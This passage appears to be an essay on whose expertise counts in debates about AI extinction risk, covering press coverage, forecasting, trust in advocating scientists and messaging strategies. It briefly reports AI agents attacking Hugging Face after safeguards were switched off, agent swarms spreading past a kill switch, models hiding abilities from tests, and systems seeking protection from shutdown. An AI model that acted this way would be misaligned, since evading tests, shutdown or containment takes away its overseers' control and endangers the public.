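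Coxon's strongest evidence concerned his colleagues' beliefs. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone, and that senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Marcus considered this the most important part of the posts. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed it publicly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend, well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki's sentence supports Coxon's picture of worried insiders but doesn't mention extinction. Coxon couldn't say how many of "the people building AI" believed it could kill everyone. Marcus presumed the belief was common but not universal.

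Coxon had much less to offer on whether the belief is true. When CNN asked him how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents. The science writer Philip Ball objected in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that this took no inside knowledge and that he could have made up the same story himself. Coxon also wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Knowing that would require comparing AI with nuclear weapons and research on deadly viruses, and working on pretraining doesn't prepare anyone to do that.

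The same standard applies to his critics. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was also forecasting when he assured readers that AI would not kill all humans by 2030, and he has no special knowledge of viruses or war either. His claim is easier to defend, though, because he only has to show that nobody has described a convincing route to extinction by then.

Coxon's policy advice was the weakest part of what he said. Five days after his posts, he told NBC that Congress should let the leading laboratories regulate themselves while it prepared a lasting framework, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. He thought the people running them sincerely wanted to slow down. Yet he had resigned saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and the Wall Street Journal had reported his view that competition makes safety trade-offs inevitable. If he is right about competition, even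 a sincere executive will cut corners unless something also restrains her rivals. He may have meant self-regulation only as a stopgap. Even so, economists and regulators who have studied this problem for decades in other industries are better qualified to advise on it than someone who has spent three years training language models.

He was more useful on the proposed "kill switch". He told NBC that one would probably work on many AI systems for now, while each is confined to a known data centre, but might fail once a swarm of agents had hacked its way across the internet. Legislators can use this claim about how systems behave without taking his advice on self-regulation.

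### What the study of expertise adds

A computer scientist might tell a Senate committee that AI could cause extinction, then recommend a law requiring a licence to train large models. Something similar happened in May 2023, when Marcus sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, which Altman also backed, as Terra Daily reported.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it as fluently as its practitioners. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test, he and one of those physicists answered the same questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't, and two chose Collins's.

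The computer scientist has contributory expertise in AI. To advise on licensing, she would need at least interactional expertise in regulation, which she could get by spending a few years among people who run licensing schemes. An experienced aviation regulator could test her by asking what happens when a company splits one large project into five small ones to avoid licensing. If the question surprises her, the committee should get its advice on licensing from someone else.

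Collins and Evans also recognise expertise in people who have no formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl accident, British government scientists misjudged how long radioactive contamination would last on the hills of Cumbria and ignored local farmers, who knew how their sheep grazed. A nurse who has used faulty hospital software, or a man whose benefits an algorithm stopped, may likewise know things about regulating AI that nobody in a laboratory knows.

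In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes people who are competent in one subject and pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, made claims about vitamin C and disease that medical researchers could not confirm. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. The software improved, but hospitals still need radiologists, whose job involves much more than reading scans.

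A trespasser can reply that her skills carry over to the new field, but she needs evidence that they do. Trespassing is also hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, which people can answer only by combining several fields. Whether AI will cause human extinction is one, since it involves computing, biology, military strategy and politics. A virologist who calls extinction impossible is trespassing as much as a computer scientist who calls it likely. Ballantyne recommends that people in this position work with experts from the other fields and lower their confidence.

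Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, is concerned with what scientists do once they have the facts. *The Honest Broker* (2007) sets out four roles, all of which the computer scientist could play:

- a pure scientist would publish her results and leave the committee to find them;
- a science arbiter would answer the senators' factual questions, such as whether tests can catch a model that hides its abilities;
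- an issue advocate would argue for the licensing law;
- an honest broker would set out licensing, audits, liability, a ban and doing nothing, and explain the likely effects of each.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which a scientist presents a political preference as if the science required it. A computer scientist does this if she says the evidence shows that Congress must license AI, because a senator could believe everything she says about the danger and still prefer to make companies liable for damage.

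Miotti openly advocates a ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and he founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that has given congressional offices a draft bill banning superintelligence. But he moves quickly from the warnings of researchers and chief executives to the claim that a worldwide ban is "the only way" to prevent extinction. Several of those executives disagree, including Dario Amodei, who shares the worry but rejects even a pause. The researchers' authority supports at most the claim that the danger is real, so Miotti needs separate arguments for the ban.

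An honest broker also makes political choices in deciding which options to list. Policymakers who see licensing listed next to a total ban may think licensing is moderate. Pielke thinks expert committees usually make better honest brokers than individuals do, partly because a single scientist rarely understands every option. The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to science arbitration, because it summarises evidence without recommending particular policies. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, argues for policies under his own name.

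### How the press chooses its experts

Few voters will check whether a researcher is qualified to make her claims, so they rely on journalists to do it. Ball thinks the press is badly equipped for the job. He believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but notes that hardly anyone asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his estimate of a risk above 10%. In Prospect, Ball recalls that the presenter of the BBC's Newsnight could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton backed that estimate on the programme.

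Politicians also rely on researchers' authority. Bernie Sanders told Newsnight that people would have to be "morons" to ignore such experts, and cited Hinton's Nobel Prize. Ball answers that cognitive scientists despair of Hinton's claims about consciousness. He makes the same complaint about optimists. Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, has said AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and Ball suggests that drug developers find this hard to take seriously.

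Prospect quotes the linguist Emily Bender criticising "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both treat all-powerful AI as inevitable and imminent, and that the media then offer readers a choice only between good supermachines and bad ones. A reporter who interviews one person from each side may look balanced while leaving out everyone who doubts that such machines are coming.

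The label "AI expert" adds to the confusion. In her article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to chess programs, protein prediction, face matching and chatbots. If so, a prize for work on one of these is weak evidence of knowledge about another. LBC, the British broadcaster that published Miotti's article, introduced him as an "AI safety expert", but "campaigner for a ban" would have been more informative.

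The claim in Ball's article that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators is too sweeping. Employees are often the only people who know what a model did in a private test or what frightened their managers. But outsiders can catch things that insiders miss or prefer not to mention. Many reporters wrote that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Timnit Gebru, quoted by yomoyomo (2026) in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, makes a similar point about blame. When a bridge falls down, she says, people ask who built such a weak bridge, not why it decided to collapse.

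### Reasons to doubt the researchers

#### They may exaggerate dangers in their own field

In his best-known study, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He found that specialists did little better than well-informed people from outside their subject, and that the experts the media consulted most were especially overconfident. This is a reason to distrust precise forecasts from famous researchers, whether they predict disaster or safety. The study does not show that specialists overestimate the risks they study, although people often cite Tetlock for that idea.

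In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the institute has scored some shorter-term ones. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and AI experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were further off, though this doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

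#### They have interests

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that many people suspect industry leaders of using fear as marketing. According to yomoyomo, the media critic Jeff Jarvis worries that uncritical coverage of executives' warnings will lead to rules that suit the executives and keep out competitors. Yomoyomo also suspects that a joint slowdown could work like a cartel.

Anthropic warned of existential risk in the prospectus for its share offering. The Japanese commentator Masayuki Hatta, whom yomoyomo quotes, points out that companies disclose risks to inform investors and perhaps to protect themselves in future lawsuits. The warning therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, and it is only weak evidence of a marketing trick.

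A policy can serve both the public and the company that proposes it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that Anthropic and other safety advocates had campaigned for export controls on chips, transparency laws and better data on AI's effects on jobs. Export controls may slow dangerous development abroad, and they certainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Even if a legislator believes Amodei is honest, she still needs someone without a stake in the outcome to tell her whether the controls work.

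Researchers who give up money have a better answer to this objection. Coxon gave up his equity, but American technology companies commonly make new employees wait a year before they own any shares, so leaving after four months would often mean losing them anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo made a clearer sacrifice in 2024 when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Such a choice is good evidence that a researcher believes what he says, but he can still be wrong about the risk.

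People other than employees also have something to gain, so disqualifying every interested party would leave few people to question. Marcus thinks organisations that warn of extinction may have raised close to a billion dollars, and he and Bender have both sold books criticising the industry.

#### Outsiders can't judge the technology

If AI researchers are biased, legislators might turn to lawyers, economists or voters. These people can't tell on their own whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good, but they can question researchers without having to defer to them. The investigators of the *Challenger* disaster included people who had never built a rocket, and they questioned the engineers who had.

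Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did this kind of work from 1972 to 1995. Its staff gathered specialists, compared policy options and usually left the choice to legislators. Pielke cites it as an example of an honest broker. Congress closed the office to save money, and many members now depend on whichever researchers come to see them.

#### They disagree with one another

Hinton and Bengio think extinction is a serious possibility, while Yann LeCun does not. So "the experts say" can't settle the question for anyone.

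A small survey by Severin Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests one reason for the disagreement among experts. Field asked 111 AI experts about common safety arguments and found that they fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

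This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worried, or that people who are already worried seek them out. Either way, a distinguished career in AI evidently doesn't guarantee that someone has studied the case for extinction risk, let alone found a flaw in it. A legislator learns more by asking two researchers which experiment or event would change their minds than by counting how many researchers are on each side.

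### What researchers themselves put first

Extinction is not the danger that most AI researchers consider most worrying. The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These came top:

| Scenario | Share saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
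| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 71% |

Every item in the table is about misuse or harm to society, and none requires an AI that humans can't control. But more than a third of researchers in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so many must worry about both kinds of risk. The researchers rated each scenario separately, so the survey doesn't show how they would divide a budget.

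The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, finding them through recent AI conferences. Of these, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% about biased decisions. The public was just as concerned about bias. But 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Experts' priorities partly reflect their own position, since people with rare technical skills have less reason to fear unemployment.

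A newspaper that reports "AI researchers warn of extinction" may accurately describe the people it interviewed and still misrepresent the profession's priorities. The surveys don't settle what governments should put first, because researchers have no special authority on whether job losses matter more than deepfakes.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Some scientists avoid policy debates because they fear people will stop believing their research. John Kotcher and his colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. One only reported a finding, others discussed risks or urged action in general, and two supported specific policies.

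Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants. His credibility suffered only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the statements. Advocacy itself apparently did little to harm his credibility, though the particular policy could matter.

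A related experiment by Lindsey Beall and her colleagues, also published in 2017, involved 2,453 Americans and covered flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Supporting a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The effect depended largely on what readers thought the scientist's motives were. This matters for employees of AI companies, whose motives people already question.

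Supporting a politician appears to be riskier. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 presidential election. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports an experiment that Floyd Jiuyun Zhang ran the following summer with more than 4,000 Americans. He told some participants about the endorsement and showed others an item about the journal's design.

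Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less. When Zhang offered them articles on how well Covid vaccines were working, their requests for ones from Nature fell by more than a third. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, but by less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Neither Kotcher nor Zhang tested AI researchers. Recommending a licensing law is closer to recommending a limit on coal emissions than to endorsing a candidate, which suggests that it would do little harm to a researcher's credibility. That could change if one American party adopted AI regulation as a cause, because recommending a policy would then begin to look like an endorsement. The experiments also measured reactions to a single message, while a well-known researcher may spend years in public arguments.

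AI scientists may also have less public trust to lose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, published in 2025, found that Americans view them more negatively than they view climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. But opinions of AI scientists were less divided by party. A warning from an AI scientist might even reassure people who think the field is reckless, though nobody has shown this.

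### When warnings don't come true

A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. This is only one person's opinion, but it shows that a warning can put off even a legislator who agrees that Congress needs to understand AI better.

AI companies have warned about their own products before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode. Bender told the BBC that the industry's frightening claims about its products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

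The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, presumably because people had learned to ignore the warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

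Extinction warnings differ from tornado warnings because nobody can collect a record of hits and misses. A 10% risk over ten years also means that, nine times out of ten, nothing happens. Suppose a senator thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% and that it is 0.1%. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the chance she should give to the higher figure is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%.

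If a researcher gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years, its survival should barely change her mind about the risk. But politicians may remember the headline and forget the 90%. Coxon wrote that his colleagues believed AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. In January 2031, his opponents will be able to quote that date, while the bias and fraud that ethics researchers warned about will have continued all along.

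A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years correcting software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. If governments regulate AI and nothing terrible happens, nobody will be able to prove that the rules prevented a disaster.

Biologists kept their standing after raising an alarm that proved excessive. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on strict precautions. As experience showed that the work was safer than they had feared, the American government relaxed its rules, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. But Berg's group had asked for time to study a danger they admitted they didn't understand, rather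 than telling the public that everyone might be dead by a certain year.

The wording of a warning can also affect whether people trust and follow it. In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Frequent false alarms made them less likely to follow advice. Volunteers who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. However, the volunteers could check these forecasts against the next morning's temperature, and nobody can check Hubinger's 10% that way.

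## Whether researchers should lead the message, defer or share it

Suppose a legislator asks a safety researcher what law to pass. She thinks AI could cause extinction, and she knows a lot about AI models but little about legislation. People who write about AI risk have recommended four courses to researchers in her position:

- lead the message, by saying plainly that AI could kill everyone and asking for a law strong enough to prevent it;
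- report the risk, but defer to policy specialists on the remedy;
- start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children;
- share the message with a coalition of people who have other complaints about AI.

### Speaking plainly about extinction

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that researchers should lead the message. He thinks many people in AI policy are embarrassed by their own beliefs, and that listeners notice this and take the danger less seriously. He once encouraged guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

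Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger you think matters most, which you can do politely. Someone who fears superintelligence above all fails his test if she tells a senator only about terrorists and bioweapons, or if she says the risk is tiny but worth attention because the stakes are so high, when she doesn't think it's tiny. A reader who disagrees with Soares about many things added that you can speak plainly without claiming that everyone will die. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% can say that the threat is real and that society is doing too little about it.

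Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised friends who were drafting it to say much more about extinction and to demand tougher rules. After the veto, one of them concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have become law, but Soares thought the bill had been too weak to be credible. In his account, it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, and people suspect another motive when a warning that everyone may die comes with such a small demand. He quoted Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who had said that AI regulation would help China or protect established companies.

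The evidence favours his friend more than Soares allows. The bill also required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and it let the state's attorney general sue. Cruz and Vance, as US senators, had no vote on it. Governor Gavin Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use. A few months after Soares wrote, California enacted the narrower SB 53, as his friend's theory would predict. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, and Soares doubts that such laws can stop anyone from building superintelligence, so he and his friend disagreed partly about what would count as success.

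Soares finds more encouragement in the early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. By his count, five of the seven national security professionals they approached praised it strongly. His friend was surprised, but pointed out that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Endorsing a book also doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public.

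#### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, thinks the main obstacle is that few officials have had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he writes that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. He admits to a conflict of interest, because CeSIA does the kind of work he wants more of.

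Segerie and his colleagues also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. But a search for exact words misses submissions that describe the danger differently. A reader found broader concerns about loss of control in about 7% of the submissions, or roughly 107. Segerie answered that only about ten described an existential threat. Few organisations raised the subject, as he says, but far more than the one that used the word "takeover".

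He illustrates what political will could achieve with estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is and 7% under a strict international agreement, though he later raised the second figure to 19%. These are one person's judgements, and the revision gives some idea of how uncertain they are.

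Gabriel Alfour helped found the campaign group ControlAI and designed its plan for lobbying legislators. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that most politicians have never heard the argument about extinction risk, and that think tanks worry too much about looking respectable. ControlAI says, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*, that more than 100 British parliamentarians support its calls for safeguards. That is good evidence that politicians will listen, though signing a statement commits them to much less than voting for a strict law.

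Events in the United States have since partly tested this theory. In the summer of 2026, Segerie counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. In September, dozens called for urgent action within three days of Jacob Coxon's post. By early December, Congress had enacted none of the main proposals. Lack of awareness was evidently one obstacle, but legislators also disagreed about remedies, and another warning won't settle that disagreement.

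#### Whether listeners follow the argument

Blunt warnings may frighten people without informing them. In November 2026 MIRI launched a public campaign with a video it plans to show in cinemas. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the video presents superintelligence as a threat to everything we love but never defines the word or explains the threat. Viewers already think extinction is bad, so they learn little. Another reader thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

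A longer explanation seems to work better, at least with a willing audience. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people heard a talk and then a conversation between two speakers. Their median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. Afterwards, 96% of respondents said the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

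A legislator who has asked for advice is more like that audience than like someone waiting for a film to start. Even so, one meeting may not achieve much. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, so he wants officials to hear the same message repeatedly from people who don't work together.

One of Soares's readers also warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it, because people feel foolish asking why. He tries to show, through his words and tone, that he thinks the claim that AI will matter enormously is easier to accept than the claim that it might want to take what humans have.

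### Reporting the risk and leaving the law to others

The second course avoids asking a computer scientist to design a law. She tells the legislator what she has seen models do and how worried she is, then recommends people who understand licensing, liability and treaties. She also avoids the stealth advocacy that Roger Pielke objects to.

Well-meant rules can do damage if they are badly written. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British AI bill with loose, emotive definitions, whose drafters didn't seem to understand how regulation works in practice. Soares and Yudkowsky, who want the strictest laws of all, say they have no expertise in political tactics.

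But policy specialists may not believe the risk is serious. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums didn't know that serious people were worried about it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, he found officials willing to discuss cyberattacks but not what might come next. Some asked him whether it was all hype.

A specialist's beliefs about the risk affect which law she recommends. Suppose that a licensing law would cost a country $50 billion and halve the probability *p* of a catastrophe that would cost it $10 trillion. The law is worth having if

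½ × *p* × $10 trillion > $50 billion,

which is true when *p* is above 1%. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% will consider the law a bargain. A specialist who thinks it is 0.1% will consider it ten times too expensive and may suggest annual reports instead. Both have done the sum correctly. The researcher meant to defer only on the law, but she has also let the specialist replace her estimate of the danger.

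The legislator can avoid this by asking the specialist what she would recommend if the risk really were 10%. The researcher can then read the draft bill and say whether it covers the systems she is worried about. She doesn't need to know much law to notice, for example, that the bill covers only models on public sale when the model that worries her is running inside a laboratory.

Some specialists prefer weak laws for reasons that have little to do with disbelief. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes superintelligence fairly seriously, by Segerie's account. But he thinks that early laws could lock in bad rules, and that the federal government is too incompetent and self-interested to use strong powers well. Segerie attributes Ball's position mainly to a low estimate of the risk, but someone who shared Segerie's estimate could have the same doubts about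 government. A researcher who has never worked in government should take those doubts seriously.

Deferring can also turn into saying nothing about the risk. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA thought about it for two weeks and declined to sign. A specialist reading the submission wouldn't have learned which risks worried the organisations, so she couldn't have designed a remedy.

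### Starting with harms people already know

Supporters of the third course are mostly concerned with voters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of extinction warnings have failed to create public pressure for regulation. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that nobody has directly tested whether these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

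#### What message tests have found

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested the messages themselves by surveying 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

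A simple way to score such a test is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one that people chose as best 1,000 times and as worst 650 times would score 0.1, and one they chose as best and worst equally often would score zero.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but their detailed results place it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the closest theme to misuse, did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest people.

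This method forces people to choose, which the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not. But the scores are only relative, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Participants were also guessing what would make them act, and people often guess wrong. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the score of a whole theme. That happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist did very badly while the other two messages averaged zero.

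The six themes did not include discrimination or privacy. Critics of extinction warnings care a great deal about both, so the test doesn't show that the critics' message would do better. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that stories about biased AI can seem as abstract to most people as extinction does.

A British experiment came closer to measuring what people do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of 3,467 adults that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Since the top harm scored 100, the index probably compares the harms with one another, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted.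 More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction did badly in both countries, but the most effective message differed between the tests. Jobs did best in the United States, where environmental harm wasn't an option, but only moderately well in Britain. A more general problem is that messages that work in a controlled setting may not work in a real campaign, as Social Change Lab acknowledged in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for research of this kind.

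How a writer tells the story may matter as much as the subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. People can evidently care about a future harm if they can picture someone suffering from it.

Surveys over time are harder to interpret. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, but the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, reportedly found that this concern had almost halved in two years. Differences in the questions might explain the gap. Until the gap is explained, it would be unwise to say that extinction warnings have made the public less worried.

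#### From chatbots to loss of control

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about familiar harms will lead to laws that also prevent catastrophes. Parents whose children have died after talking to chatbots might demand safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. A government with such tests in place for chatbots could later add tests for loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might pass only age limits.

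There is some precedent for laws growing in this way. Molly Russell, a British teenager, died in 2017 after seeing harmful material online, and a coroner later found that the material had contributed to her death. Her father's campaign helped bring about the UK's Online Safety Act. The government has since added duties to the Act and extended it to AI chatbots. But these extensions all concern what people see or do online. A regulator that checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would need different staff and powers to check whether a laboratory can contain its newest model.

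#### The honesty objection

Soares and Yudkowsky reject this approach in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book. They say that people are good at spotting dishonesty, and that arguments about problems the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong. They also think that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism won't stop companies from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead the public from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

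Their objection is right in some cases. Suppose the researcher wants to limit how much computing power companies can use to train a model, because she fears people will lose control of it. If she tells the legislator that the limit will protect children from chatbots, she is misleading him. He may discover that small models can harm children too, and wonder why she proposed the limit.

But she can support a child-safety law honestly if she thinks it is good for children. She doesn't have to list every reason she cares about AI, as long as she doesn't pretend that child safety is why she came to see the legislator. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves want campaigners to connect familiar harms openly to wider rules. If the legislator would feel tricked on reading her other writing the next day, she should have told him more.

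People who work on present harms could also object. A safety group that campaigns against biased hiring only to attract support may give up a clause on hiring as soon as someone offers it one on superintelligence. It would then have used job applicants' stories without helping them.

### Joining with other people

The fourth option is to build a larger group whose members don't have to agree about extinction. Its size matters because politicians fear voters, and AI is still a low priority for voters. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that the American government could stop the race to superintelligence if AI risk became one of the country's top two or three priorities, because the race depends on only a few thousand experts and a few chip factories.

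Campaigners against extinction risk are far from having large numbers on their own. In February 2026 PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of frontier AI, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. It was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. By comparison, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were fighting such projects.

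PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the London marchers that they had different concerns but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, said that immediate and future harms "don't have to be played out against each other". Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines don't make people less worried about present harms, which gives her view some support.

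Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people outside the field) also warns of the danger in a movement made up of specialists. The suspect in an attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable when a small technical community raised the alarm about extinction. But one attack is weak evidence for this, and a bigger movement could also attract violent people.

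#### A tent for people who don't fear extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think extinction warnings are mistaken, but they agree with safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics and large cyberattacks, and that AI makes both more dangerous. They also agree that it is worth studying whether swarms of AI agents could take over the internet. Someone can therefore join a campaign for better defences without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

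Narayanan and Kapoor have also shown how such an agreement can work. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who had described superintelligence arriving within a few years. The two groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that transparency and audits are useful. They still disagreed openly about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

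But a list everyone accepts may leave out what some members want most. Kokotajlo's readers might think audits are far too weak to prevent a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose anything much stronger. Members can still argue for their own demands under their own names, as long as the coalition doesn't ask them to keep quiet.

#### The case against a mass movement

A popular movement is much harder to control than an agreement between a few writers. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued that safety advocates couldn't steer a popular movement they started. He warned that it would probably demand blunt policies that do little about catastrophic risk, and that the advocates could lose the credibility they need for careful negotiations. A reader's comment on *The dial of progress* similarly warns that mass movements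 are hard to aim, while AI may need very specific solutions, and that political polarisation would make those solutions harder to discuss sensibly.

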